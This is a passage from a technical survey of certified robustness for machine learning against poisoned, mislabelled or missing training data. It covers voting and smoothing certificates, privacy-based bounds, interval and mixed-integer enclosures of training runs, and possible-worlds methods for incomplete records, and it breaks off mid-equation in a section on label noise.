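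Noise also makes images harder to learn from. One remedy is to clean the noisy images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before training on them. Cleaning doesn't weaken the certificate, because the proof holds for any learning procedure, and everything done after the noise is added counts as part of that procedure. With Gaussian noise, the threat model is still limited to small changes to images, with their labels unchanged. The proof fails unless the diffusion model was trained on data the adversary could not alter.

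### Limits on several faults at once

Rose and Oprea's framework combines subsampling with noise on features, labels and the test input, and sets four separate limits on the adversary. They analyse each ingredient separately and combine the results by general rules, whereas earlier methods needed a new proof for every combination of noise and threat model.

The shared tool is the *f*-divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, which includes total variation distance. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues had shown in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020) how to turn limits on such measures into a certificate. The method finds the vote shares within those limits that are worst for the winner. If the winner still leads, the prediction is safe.

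To find the limits, Rose and Oprea group the random samples by the number of altered records in each. In the CIFAR-10 example, with 20 altered images and samples of 500, suppose each altered image moves by at most 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.35 per pixel. The labels and the test image stay clean.

| Altered images in the sample | Probability | Largest share of these votes that can change, without noise | With noise |
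|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.819 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.164 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.78 |

Multiplying each probability by the share that can change and summing the products gives 0.18 without noise, which is the *d* of plain bagging, and about 0.10 with noise. The gap between the top two classes therefore has to exceed only about 0.20 with noise, instead of 0.36. But noisy images make the models less accurate, which can shrink the gap, so noise helps only if the gap shrinks by less than the threshold does.

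For altered records, the framework gives the same certificates as Jia and colleagues' bagging. It also reproduces BagFlip's certificates and, under RAB's own threat model, RAB's. For label noise, it gives the tightest certificate possible from the vote shares, but it has to estimate those shares by training many models, which Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear method avoids. It doesn't cover inserted or deleted records.

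Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for each MNIST certificate and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 certificate. Their results also hold with 99.9% confidence for the whole test set. On MNIST, when the adversary was limited to a distance of 1 per image, their method allowed much larger budgets than plain bagging did. At a distance of 2, this advantage almost disappeared. Plain bagging was always more accurate on clean data.

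Against backdoors, they compared their method with RAB on the digits one and seven, allowing a distance of 1 for each altered training image and for the test image. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the training images were altered, while theirs was still above 45% at 2%. The improvement comes from subsampling, since each model is trained on only a few of the altered images. But 45% is weak for a two-class task, where always predicting the same class is right about half the time.

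Random label noise helped only on tasks with two classes. In telling the digits one and seven apart, heavy noise on both images and labels gave certificates that held with up to 3.5% of records altered, a higher share than with plain bagging. With ten classes, label noise gave no improvement. An image still carries plenty of information after some noise, but the model can learn what the image shows only from its label. Rose and Oprea say they don't yet understand well how to balance subsampling against noise.

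### Certificates from private training

A differentially private training procedure is designed to keep the model from revealing individual records. Under the usual definition, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε, plus a small additive term δ. Engineers typically achieve this by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding noise to the step. Because changing one record then has little effect on the result, an attacker who poisons the data also has little influence.

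If we ignore δ, changing *r* records can multiply a probability by at most *e*^(*r*ε). The winner's vote share can shrink by at most this factor and the runner-up's can grow by at most the same factor, so the prediction holds if the winner's share is more than *e*^(2*r*ε) times the runner-up's. With ε = 0.3 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the certificate covers three changed records. It also covers insertions and deletions if the privacy guarantee does.

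Ma, Zhu and Hsu used this property in 2019 to certify average accuracy instead of single predictions. Again ignoring δ, a private procedure with 95% expected accuracy on clean data keeps at least 95% × *e*^(−*r*ε) when *r* records change. With ε at 0.3 and ten changed records, this lower bound is below 5%. Jia and colleagues tested the method on ones and sevens at this privacy level, using 1,000 private models, each trained on the entire training set. Its certified accuracy against 50 changed records was zero.

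The bound is weak partly because it compounds the effect of one record *r* times. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) improved the analysis of several changed records for a common private training method that draws random batches and adds Gaussian noise. According to Rose and Oprea, this also extended the guarantee from average accuracy to individual predictions.

In May 2026 Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues applied the same idea to backdoors. They treat training and the noisy classification of a test input as two private steps, and combine the full privacy profiles of both. A privacy profile gives the smallest δ for every ε. It contains the same information as one of the *f*-divergences in Rose and Oprea's framework, so the two approaches can lead to the same certificates.

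One of their methods reduces the number of models by going back to partitioning the training data and training one model on each part. To classify an image, the procedure picks a part at random, adds noise to the image and records the vote of that part's model. Suppose there are 50 parts, the adversary has altered five of them, and the trigger can change at most 20% of an unaffected model's votes on noisy copies of the image. At most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%, of all votes can then change, so the prediction holds if the gap between the top two classes' vote shares exceeds twice that, or 0.56. The engineer still has to classify many noisy copies of each image to estimate the vote shares, but the same 50 models can be used for any number of test images.

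## Bounding every possible outcome of a training run

Voting and smoothing change the training procedure and usually need many models. Another family of methods certifies a single network trained in the ordinary way. These methods calculate an enclosure, a region containing every set of parameters that the training run could have produced from data within the corruption budget. If every set of parameters in the enclosure gives the same prediction for a test case, the methods certify that prediction.

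The enclosure may also contain parameters that no permitted data could produce. The method is still sound, but it cannot certify a prediction if even one such set of parameters would change it. Most research in this area is therefore about making enclosures smaller.

### One training step

Gradient descent starts from initial parameters and works through the training records in batches. For each record it calculates a gradient, which measures how the model's error on that record would change if each parameter moved slightly. It averages the gradients over the batch, multiplies the average by a number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

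*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does the same calculation with ranges instead of single numbers. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, which are equal at the start because the engineer knows the initial values. For each record in a batch, the method calculates limits on the gradient twice, once as if the record were clean and once as if an adversary had altered it. The difference between the two sets of limits is how much further corrupting that record could shift the gradient.

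If the adversary can corrupt *n* records in the batch, the method adds up the limits for clean records and adds the *n* largest additional changes that corruption could cause. It divides the result by the batch size and multiplies it by the learning rate to get limits on the step, then subtracts the step from the current enclosure to get the new one. After the last batch, the method calculates the range of scores each class could receive for a test case. It certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest for every other class.

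Other threat models need a different sum. If the adversary can delete records, the upper limit is the sum without the *n* smallest gradients and the lower limit is the sum without the *n* largest. If the adversary can replace records with anything, a gradient could be arbitrarily large, so the engineer must cap every gradient at a fixed maximum. The certificate then applies only to a model trained with the same cap.

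Bounding the outcomes with interval arithmetic, which treats each quantity as a separate range, typically adds less computation than a second training run would, but the resulting bounds are loose.

### Twenty steps with one parameter

The looseness appears even in a model that has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ*x* for a record with feature *x* and label *y*. Suppose every *x* is 1 or −1 and the loss is the squared error, (θ*x* − *y*)². The learning rate is 0.1, each batch has 20 records, and at most two labels in each batch are wrong, each by at most 0.5.

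The gradient for one record is 2*x*(θ*x* − *y*), which equals 2θ − 2*xy* because *x*² is 1. An error of 0.5 in the label changes the gradient by at most 1. Two such errors change the average gradient over 20 records by at most 0.1. The update multiplies this by the learning rate, so one batch can move the parameter by at most 0.01 from where clean data would have put it.

Later steps wear that deviation down. If *m* is the batch average of *xy*, the new parameter is

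θ − 0.1 × (2θ − 2*m*) = 0.8θ + 0.2*m*

Each step shrinks any earlier deviation to 80% of its size and adds at most 0.01. After 20 steps the deviation is at most 0.049, and it stays below 0.05 however long training continues.

Interval arithmetic misses this because θ appears twice on the left-hand side. Suppose the limits on θ are its clean value plus or minus *r*. The first θ contributes an uncertainty of *r*, and the gradient contributes 0.1 × 2*r*. Interval arithmetic adds the two, as if θ could be at its upper limit in one place and its lower limit in the other. The calculated uncertainty grows to 1.2*r* + 0.01, when the true figure is 0.8*r* + 0.01.

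| Steps | Largest true deviation | Deviation allowed by interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 73 |

Suppose clean data would have led to θ = 1 after 20 steps, and an operator raises an alarm when the prediction is above 0.5. For a test case with *x* = 1, these label errors can only move the prediction between 0.95 and 1.05, so they cannot prevent the alarm. The interval enclosure runs from about −0.9 to 2.9, which includes values below 0.5, so it cannot certify the alarm.

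With many parameters, the bounds are loose for a second reason. The method picks the worst *n* records separately for each parameter, while a real adversary has to corrupt the same *n* records for all of them.

A third comes from counting bad records by batch. The method allows *n* bad records in every batch, so the enclosure in the example covers 40 wrong labels over 20 batches if each batch has two. But an adversary who knows the order of the records could put three wrong labels in one batch, which the enclosure doesn't cover. The guarantee for the whole data set therefore holds for only two wrong labels. If the adversary can't predict the order, bad records will probably spread out, and the engineer can claim that the guarantee covers more of them, with a small probability of error.

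### What interval bounds can still certify

To measure the looseness, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues trained a ten-parameter model on 128 points and allowed one flipped label, which left few enough possibilities to retrain the model for every flip. They then added up the widths of the ranges for all ten parameters. Interval arithmetic gave a total of 339.7 in about two seconds, while an exact calculation over the whole run gave 15.3 in 54 minutes. Each limit in the exact calculation was reached by some label flip.

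Intervals do better when batches are large and training is short, because *n* bad records are then a small share of each batch and the errors have few steps to grow. In one experiment, researchers first trained a network on retinal scans, leaving out any that showed drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. They then trained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen.

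The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 of the 3,000 drusen labels in each batch could be wrong. A hospital with these results would know that the new scans had improved the model even if nearly a fifth of their labels were wrong. Changes to the images did more harm, and the certified accuracy fell below the original network's accuracy once about 500 scans per batch could change by more than 0.02 per pixel. The certificates also start from the original network, so they don't cover faults in the data that trained it.

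Sosnin and colleagues computed their bounds against label flips on MNIST in a few seconds, but Levine and Feizi's vote among 3,000 networks gave stronger guarantees for every number of flipped labels compared. Sosnin's method did better than randomised smoothing only when few labels were flipped. Sosnin and colleagues also had to compress the images to 32 features first, because their bounds are especially loose for tasks with more than two classes. The method's main attraction is that it certifies a single model with little extra computation.

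The version for deleted records is also useful when there is no adversary. People sometimes withdraw their data, and the operator may then have to retrain. If a prediction is certified for up to *n* deletions, the operator knows that retraining without *n* or fewer of the records would not change it.

### Exact bounds for each step

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) removes the first source of looseness by bounding each training step exactly. It writes the step as a set of equations that link the records, the old parameters, the gradients and the new parameters. A solver then searches for the smallest and largest values of each new parameter that satisfy all the equations. Because θ is the same unknown wherever it appears, the solver can't set it high in one equation and low in another. In the one-parameter example, this method would give the true deviation of 0.049.

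Their illustration is a small network with two inputs, each between 0 and 2. One hidden unit adds the inputs and another takes their difference, and the output is the second unit minus the first. Interval arithmetic puts the output between −4 and 2. An output of 2 would require the inputs to sum to 0 and differ by 2, which is impossible. The exact range is −4 to 0.

The equations multiply unknown parameters by unknown inputs, and each hidden unit adds a yes-or-no variable for whether it is switched on. Such problems are called mixed-integer programs. Solvers search through combinations of values for the yes-or-no variables and discard whole groups of combinations at a time. MIBP-Cert must solve two of these problems for each parameter at every step.

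The benefit of MIBP-Cert appears when the faults are larger. In one test, every feature in the training data could change by up to 0.01. The task was Two Moons, an artificial data set of points in two interlocking half-circles. MIBP-Cert certified correct predictions for 81.4% of the test points, compared with 69.0% for Abstract Gradient Training and 71.5% for FullCert, an earlier interval method by the same three researchers. When features could change by only 0.0001, all three methods certified between 83% and 84%. On a data set of breast-cancer measurements, with changes of up to 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 51% of cases and FullCert 38%.

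All these results were for networks with two layers of 20 units. Even with the smallest changes on Two Moons, one pass through the training data took about 19 seconds, compared with a few hundredths of a second for the interval methods. Increasing the number of parameters from 102 to 152 made the first pass nearly six times slower.

MIBP-Cert can also describe data errors that don't fit a simple limit on distance. Lorenz and colleagues used a survey of 714 people over 50 to predict how often they visit a doctor. They assumed that any respondent might have rated their mental health one grade too high. 91.5% of the predictions could not have changed because of such errors. The model was right only 56% of the time, so many of these stable predictions were wrong. MIBP-Cert can also represent a blank answer as a variable that may take any valid value.

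Lorenz and colleagues argue that their enclosures, unlike interval enclosures, can shrink as training converges. The argument assumes a convex loss (one with a single valley), which neural networks generally don't have, but they report that the enclosures didn't grow uncontrollably in their experiments.

MIBP-Cert's bounds can still be loose because it stores only a separate range for each parameter after each step. If one parameter can be high only when another is low, the stored ranges also allow both to be high, and the next step starts from that larger set. In the ten-parameter experiment described above, computing exact bounds one step at a time reduced the total width only from 339.7 to 198.5, while treating all 14 steps as a single problem reduced it to 15.3.

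### Networks of infinite width

For very wide networks, we can analyze the result of training directly instead of following each step. The neural tangent kernel gives a number for each pair of records, which measures how much a training step on one record changes the network's output on the other. These numbers normally change during training, but they change less in wider networks and stay fixed in the limit of infinite width. In that limit, and with a suitable loss, the trained network is equivalent to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that is trained to find the widest possible gap between two classes.

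A short list of equations and inequalities completely describes the final state of a support vector machine. Sabanayagam and colleagues start from two nested problems, in which an adversary picks the most harmful labels and training then finds the best fit to them. They replace the inner problem with the equations and inequalities that its solution must satisfy. This leaves a single problem, which they rewrite without products of unknowns so that a mixed-integer solver can handle it. The method is sound and complete for the support vector machine because none of these steps involves an approximation.

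The kernel depends only on the features, so changing the labels doesn't affect it. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) had already covered changes to the features, which do alter the kernel, for graph networks, which learn from records and the links between them. Sabanayagam and colleagues extended its framework to labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the same kernel in EnsembleCert to count how many label flips each base model can withstand.

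These certificates describe only the end of training, so they don't depend on batch order. They are approximate for networks of ordinary width, as is EnsembleCert's infinite-width calculation.

### The whole run as one problem

In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues encoded the adversary's choice of records, every training step and the final test in a single mixed-integer program. The program never replaces the parameters with an enclosure, so no precision is lost between steps. The method works for neural networks in principle, but their experiments used only linear models.

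While it runs, the solver tracks the damage done by the worst attack it has found so far and a proven upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, that attack is provably the worst possible. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate, though it may overstate the worst-case damage.

The researchers gave the solver one hour per problem. Their three data sets had 80, 100 and 320 training records. On Halfmoons, which has 100 records, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack only for budgets below six label flips. There are about 79 million ways to flip up to five of 100 labels, and allowing a sixth adds another 1.2 billion. For budgets of up to about four flips, the researchers could also find the worst attack by retraining the model for every combination, because such a small model trains very quickly.

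Older methods such as Abstract Gradient Training and MIBP-Cert gave a certified accuracy of zero in all of these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small data sets, in which each bad record has more influence than in the experiments those methods were designed for. The exact method is therefore most useful where data are scarce, and it can't yet handle large data sets.

The solver also produces the worst attack, so an engineer can examine it. In the set of 320 records on diabetes progression, the adversary could change 50 labels by up to 0.5 each. The worst attack made the training error swing up and down, so the model never settled.

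### The same seed and the same order

Abstract Gradient Training, MIBP-Cert and the exact method all compare training runs that differ only in the data. The runs start from the same random initial parameters and use the same settings, and an altered record takes the same place in the same batch as the original. Each guarantee therefore applies to one random seed and one order of the data.

An engineer can satisfy most of this by saving the seed and the order. The certificate then shows whether this particular run would have given the same prediction with clean data. If the engineer retrains with a new seed, the certificate doesn't apply to the new model, even if the data are unchanged.

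The assumption fails if bad data can influence anything else about the run. Someone who controls when records arrive may also control which batch they go into. Tuning the learning rate on the received data also breaks the assumption, just as tuning the number of neighbours did for the clinic.

One way to relax the assumption is to start with a range of initial parameters instead of fixed ones, but the enclosure is then wide before training begins and the calculation takes longer.

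### Barrier certificates

Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, borrow a technique that control engineers use to prove that a machine never enters a dangerous state. They call a set of parameters unsafe if it lowers test accuracy by more than a chosen amount. They then look for a function of the parameters, called a barrier, that is zero or negative for all the initial parameters and positive for all the unsafe ones. If the barrier is zero or negative before a training step on permitted data, it must also be zero or negative afterward. If such a function exists, training can never reach the unsafe parameters.

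Nobody can derive such a function by hand for a neural network, so Taheri and colleagues train a second network to act as the barrier, using a sample of training runs with altered features. If the barrier passes on 688 fresh runs, they can claim with 99.9% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of cases. The method requires little knowledge of the model. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs.

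The 1% refers to runs drawn in the same way as the sample. An adversary doesn't draw attacks at random and may find the cases where the barrier fails. The result is therefore weaker than a certificate in the sense used so far.

### Models that keep learning

Some models never finish training. A spam filter, for example, may update every day on messages that users report. An adversary can watch how the filter changes and choose the next false reports accordingly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies certificates against adversaries that adapt to a model as it learns.

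Sosnin and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the data, their order and the initial parameters. If the data set is fixed, such an adversary gains nothing by adapting its attack during training, because it could work out in advance everything it would see by waiting. With a live stream, nobody knows the later records in advance, so an adversary who waits can respond to them.

Enclosures that advance one batch at a time suit this setting fairly well. Each step allows for any parameters in the current enclosure and any choice of *n* bad records in the new batch, including choices made after watching the model. The operator can update the enclosure whenever a batch arrives and then certify the current model's predictions. The operator can't yet certify future predictions because they depend on records that don't exist.

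Over a long stream, the total deviation depends on whether old errors fade. In the one-parameter example, each step removes a fifth of the accumulated deviation, so the true deviation always stays below 0.05, even with two wrong labels in every batch. If nothing pulled the parameter back, errors of 0.01 per batch could add up to 1 after 100 batches. Interval arithmetic can't show that errors fade, even when they do, and by the fortieth batch its limit on the deviation has passed 70. An operator who relies on intervals would regularly have to return to a saved model with a narrow enclosure and retrain it on checked records.

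## Missing values and certain predictions

When missing values are the only faults in the training data, they can be counted, so there is no need to assume a corruption budget. A certificate only has to hold for every value the missing entries could take.

Database researchers have long used possible worlds to reason about missing values. A possible world is one of the complete data sets that an incomplete one could stand for. If one patient's age is missing and could be anything from 18 to 100, there is one world for each age, and if several values are missing, there is one for each combination. Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020) brought this idea to machine learning in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*. They call a prediction certain if the model would make it whichever possible world it was trained on. A certain prediction is therefore a kind of certificate, for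 a threat model in which each missing value can take any of its possible values and everything else stays unchanged.

### Four records and one blank

Suppose a clinic gives each new lesion the label of the training record most similar to it in width and height. One record's height is missing, and the clinic knows only that it is a whole number from 2 to 14 mm.

| Record | Width (mm) | Height (mm) | Label |
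|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | benign |
| B | 5 | 4 | benign |
| C | 12 | 11 | malignant |
| D | 10 | missing | malignant |

One patient has a lesion 5 mm wide and 5 mm high. Record B differs from it by 1 mm. Record D differs by at least 5 mm in width alone, so it can't be the nearest record, whatever its height. The prediction is "benign" in all 13 worlds, so it is certain.

Another patient's lesion is 8 mm wide and 5 mm high. Record B is about 3.2 mm away. Record D is closer if its height is from 3 to 7 mm, and farther away otherwise. Five worlds therefore give "malignant" and eight give "benign", so neither prediction is certain.

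A common remedy is to fill in the average of the known heights, which is 7 mm. The model would then predict "malignant" for this patient, with no sign that eight of the 13 possible heights give the opposite answer. That fraction is not a probability, because some heights may be much more likely than others.

### Avoiding the list of worlds

Karlaš and colleagues define two queries. The checking query checks whether every world gives the same prediction, and the counting query counts how many worlds give each one. The clinic can answer both by going through its 13 worlds, but 100 incomplete records with five candidate values each would produce about 10⁷⁰ worlds, too many to go through.

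For nearest-neighbour classifiers with two classes, the checking query needs only one world per class. To find out whether any world gives "malignant", the program builds the world most favourable to that answer by moving every incomplete malignant record as close to the patient as its candidates allow, and every incomplete benign record as far away as possible. If "benign" still wins the vote there, it wins in every world. For the second patient, this world sets record D's height to 5 mm and "malignant" wins, so "benign" is not certain. The shortcut doesn't work with three or more classes, because the result also depends on how the remaining votes split among the other classes.

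The counting query can be answered by multiplying, without listing every possible world. When the classifier uses one neighbour, a candidate version of a record is the nearest only in worlds where every other record takes a version that is farther away. If there are two other records, one with two such versions and the other with three, the candidate is nearest in 2 × 3 = 6 worlds. Adding up these products for all candidates with the same label gives the number of worlds in which the classifier predicts that label. With more neighbours, the program also has to track how many of them carry each label, but its running time still grows only slightly faster than the number of candidates.

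Both queries assume that the labels are complete and correct, so they cover only gaps in the features.

### How much cleaning is enough

The counts can also guide data cleaning. Karlaš and colleagues built a procedure called CPClean that uses a validation set, a group of complete records kept out of training. If every validation prediction is certain, further cleaning can't change the model's accuracy on that set, so the work can stop. Otherwise, CPClean picks the record whose true value is expected to remove the most uncertainty from the validation predictions. A person looks up that value, and the procedure repeats.

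The researchers tested CPClean on four data sets, with three neighbours and 1,000 validation records. The baby-product data had real gaps, mostly brands that a web scraper had failed to collect, which the researchers found by searching online. In the other three, they deleted values themselves, more often from the features that mattered most.

| Data set | Accuracy with averages or commonest values filled in | Accuracy with true values | Incomplete records cleaned before CPClean stopped | Accuracy gap closed after cleaning 20% |
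|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products | 58.9% | 66.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Supreme | 87.7% | 96.8% | 15% | 100% |
| Bank | 55.8% | 64.3% | 93% | 52% |
| Puma | 74.7% | 79.4% | 63% | 40% |

By the time it stopped, CPClean had closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap on every data set. On Bank, making every validation prediction certain took almost as much work as cleaning everything, but on average across the data sets, cleaning just 20% of the incomplete records closed 66% of the gap. On Supreme, cleaning in random order required cleaning nearly all the incomplete records to reach the point that CPClean reached with 15%. On Puma, a general-purpose cleaning program that guessed the most likely value for each blank, without considering the classifier, led to lower accuracy than filling the blanks with simple averages.

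The guarantee requires the true value to be among the candidates, and this experiment did not strictly meet that condition. Each missing number had five candidates, such as the column's minimum, mean and maximum, and the simulated human cleaner chose the one closest to the truth. The accuracy figures suggest the closest candidate was good enough for cleaning, but a prediction that is the same for all five candidates could still change at a value between them.

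### One model for every world

If every way of filling in the missing values leads to the same model, nobody needs to fill them in. *Certain and Approximately Certain Models for Statistical Learning* (Zhen, Aryal and colleagues, 2024) defines a certain model as one that has the lowest possible training error however the missing values are filled in.

For linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the features, they prove an exact test. An engineer fits the model using only the complete columns and calculates each record's residual, the difference between its prediction and its label. A certain model exists if and only if every incomplete column meets two conditions:

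- Every record with a blank in that column has a residual of zero.
- If we multiply each known value in the column by its record's residual, the products add up to zero.

Suppose a model predicts a hospital stay of ten days for each of four patients, who stayed 11, 9, 10 and 10 days. The residuals (predicted minus actual) are −1, 1, 0 and 0. A blood test gave 3, 3 and 5 for the first three patients, and the fourth result is missing. Multiplying each known result by that patient's residual gives −3, 3 and 0, which add up to zero. The missing result can't change this sum because the fourth patient's residual is zero, so ignoring the blood test is optimal whatever the missing result is. If the second patient's result had been 4, the products would add up to 1. Using the blood test would then reduce the training error, and the best weight for it would depend on the missing value.

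Real data rarely meet such exact conditions. Zhen and colleagues tested eight data sets with real gaps and found certain models for two, a log of American football plays and a set of COVID-19 hospital statistics. This saved a lot of work filling in blanks, which appeared in more than half of the 60,229 hospital records. But both tasks seem to have been unusually easy, since the model's test error rounded to 0.00 on each. When the complete columns predict every label perfectly, all the residuals are zero and both conditions hold automatically.

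Two more data sets had an approximately certain model, meaning one whose training error is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum however the missing values are filled in. The other four had neither a certain nor an approximately certain model. One of them was a breast-cancer data set in which only about 2% of the records had missing values, so having few gaps does not guarantee either kind of model.

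The approximate version is also harder to prove. Zhen and colleagues argue that the worst world sets every missing value to one end of its range if the ranges are wide enough. With 100 missing values there are 2¹⁰⁰ such worlds, so their general algorithm checks a random sample of them and may miss the worst. They give a faster method for linear regression that doesn't rely on sampling, but the data must meet a further condition.

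For classification, the researchers studied support vector machines. A certain model of this kind gives the incomplete features no weight, and the incomplete records must lie far enough from the boundary that removing them wouldn't move it. When the researchers deleted values at random from three complete data sets, they found a certain linear model mostly when no more than 1% of the records had gaps, and never at 10%. For each setting where they found one, they averaged results over three damaged copies that had a certain model, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a certain model still exists after random deletions.

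The test for linear regression or a support vector machine takes about as long as training one model, so an engineer can try it before cleaning the data without losing much time.

### Training with unknown values

When the worlds lead to different models, the ZORRO system from *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measures how different the models are by calculating a range for each parameter and each prediction.

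ZORRO writes each unknown value as a formula. A height between 2 and 14 mm becomes 8 + 6ε, where ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Training uses these formulas, so the model's parameters also become formulas in the same symbols. The set of values these formulas can take together is a zonotope, a shape with flat faces.

Sharing symbols avoids the needless widening that intervals cause. In the earlier one-parameter example, intervals turned an uncertainty of *r* into 1.2*r* at each step. With a symbol, the same step gives *r*ε − 0.2*r*ε = 0.8*r*ε, which is the true uncertainty.

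Missing features, unlike wrong labels, fill the formulas with products of symbols such as ε₁ε₂, because training multiplies features by parameters and both come to contain symbols. Their number can grow exponentially with the number of training steps. ZORRO replaces these products with new symbols that cover at least the same range, then merges symbols to keep the formulas short. This is sound but loses precision, and Zhu and colleagues show a case where the ranges keep growing as training continues.

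For ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large parameters, they skip the training steps and solve directly for a zonotope that a further step would leave unchanged. They prove that this zonotope contains the best parameters for every possible world. The result doesn't depend on a random seed or the order of the records.

ZORRO was tested on predicting fuel consumption for 392 cars and medical charges for 1,338 people. The tests made some of the training values uncertain and counted a prediction as robust if its range was narrow enough, which for the cars meant less than 5% of the full range of labels. When only labels were uncertain, ZORRO always certified more predictions than an earlier interval method. At larger uncertainties, the interval method failed on most test cases while ZORRO could still certify all of them. Uncertainty in the cars' weights left fewer predictions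 robust than similar uncertainty in the labels.

Zhu and colleagues also compared ZORRO's range for the test error with the true range, which they found by checking every world. The two ranges were close when the uncertainty was small, but the gap widened as it grew. In another experiment, they estimated the effect of a treatment after filling in missing values from similar records. The estimate sometimes had the wrong sign, so a helpful treatment could have looked harmful. ZORRO's range is guaranteed to contain the estimate from the complete data if the assumed ranges contain the missing values.

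A range is also the natural certificate for other numerical predictions. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) points out that certifying one exact number is practically impossible when the output can vary continuously, so it seeks a range that holds when an adversary has corrupted up to a given number of training records.

### Answers that have not arrived

Some models adapt to one person from a handful of their answers, some of which may be missing. In *Can the Remaining Answers Change the Prediction?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) check every way of filling in the missing answers to see whether the prediction could change. They compare this to calling an election when the uncounted votes can no longer change the winner.

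The model processes the questions with a neural network, but each answer only adds an amount to the score of each possible prediction. To find the worst case for a rival prediction, the program gives each missing answer the value that most raises the rival's score relative to the leading prediction's. Because the amount each answer adds doesn't depend on the other answers, summing these amounts gives the exact worst case without listing every way to fill in the missing answers.

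One test used 108 clinicians' ratings of symptoms in simulated psychiatric interviews. Another used ten experts' classifications of therapists' remarks in counselling demonstrations. The check certified 5.4% of predictions for the clinicians and 10.5% for the counselling experts when a random half of each person's earlier ratings was hidden. These figures rose to 13.7% and 28.6% when the program first collected the ratings that could change the scores most.

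Of the predictions certified in this way, 10.3% and 5.6% were still wrong. Many of the certified predictions would have been the same whatever ratings a person gave. The program certified only 8.0% of the clinicians' predictions that did depend on their ratings. Siddappa and colleagues keep the trained network fixed, so their certificates don't cover gaps in its training data.

### Ranges, reasons and deep networks

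Most of these guarantees depend on an assumed range for the missing values. In the clinic's table, ruling out heights below 8 mm would make "benign" certain for the second patient, but that certificate would be false if record D's true height were 5 mm. A wider range is safer but allows fewer guarantees. Zhen and colleagues' test for linear regression allows a missing value to be any number, which is partly why certain models are so rare.

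Choosing a range is hardest when values are missing for a reason. *Conformal Inference For Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (2025) lists the three standard cases. Values may be missing completely at random, as when a technician drops a test tube. They may be missing at random, a weaker condition in which other recorded information explains the gaps. Or they may be missing not at random, where the value itself affects whether it is recorded. Statistical prediction intervals that don't account for these differences can be invalid.

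Possible-worlds methods don't require an assumption about why a value is missing, as long as the range they use contains the true value. But engineers often set that range from the observed values. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) gives the example of affluent people, who are less likely to disclose their income. If the richest respondents leave the field blank, their incomes may be higher than any recorded, and a range that stops at the highest recorded income would exclude them. These methods also don't cover people who never answered the survey, because the data contain no record of them to fill in.

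Current methods still cannot handle most deep networks. Zhen and colleagues replaced the deep network with a support vector machine designed to imitate it, and their condition allows only one missing value per record. They found no certain model this way, and the support vector machine classified poorly, with about 52% accuracy on one two-class task. Zhu and colleagues expect ZORRO to be difficult to extend beyond linear models. MIBP-Cert can handle missing values, but so far only for very small networks.

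Voting methods work with deep networks, and they can treat an incomplete record as an altered one. But for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, Levine and Feizi's certificate covers only four altered records out of 50,000. That is a much smaller share than the 2% to 94% of records that had gaps in Zhen and colleagues' eight data sets.

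## Label noise and the audit of training data

A wrong label doesn't stand out the way a blank field does, so anyone who relies on a certificate has to find out whether the number of wrong records in the data is within the corruption budget. Typical error rates are far above most budgets. *FunnelAL* (2026), which tests a method for choosing which records people should label, cites estimates of about 5% errors in databases built without special precautions and 8% to 38.5% wrong labels in real image collections. Levine and Feizi's budget of 392 label flips on CIFAR-10 is only 0.8% of the training set.

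### Where label errors fall

Under the simplest model, symmetric noise, every record has the same chance of getting a wrong label, and all the wrong labels are equally likely. At a 5% noise rate, 50,000 records will have about 2,500 wrong labels, and the actual count will rarely differ from 2,500 by more than 100.

Real labeling mistakes are less evenly spread across classes. Under class-conditional noise, the error rate depends on the true class. For example, a clinic might label 20% of its malignant scans benign but only 5% of its benign scans malignant. A table called the transition matrix lists the probability of each recorded label for each true class.

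The error rate can also depend on the record itself, since a faint tumour is easier to miss than an obvious one. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* that ambiguous or degraded records are more likely to be mislabelled, which class-conditional models do not account for.

Clustered errors can do much more harm than scattered ones. In the clinic's 4-to-1 vote among five neighbours, random errors at a rate of 5% reverse the result about 1.3% of the time. If the scans near this patient's are hard to read and 30% of their labels are wrong, the errors reverse it 27% of the time, even if the error rate across the whole data set is still 5%.

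### Correcting for known error rates

Engineers who know the error rates can allow for them in training. Suppose that among many scans with the same features, 45% carry the label "malignant". If *p* is the true share of malignant scans, and the clinic's error rates are 20% and 5% as above, then

0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.45

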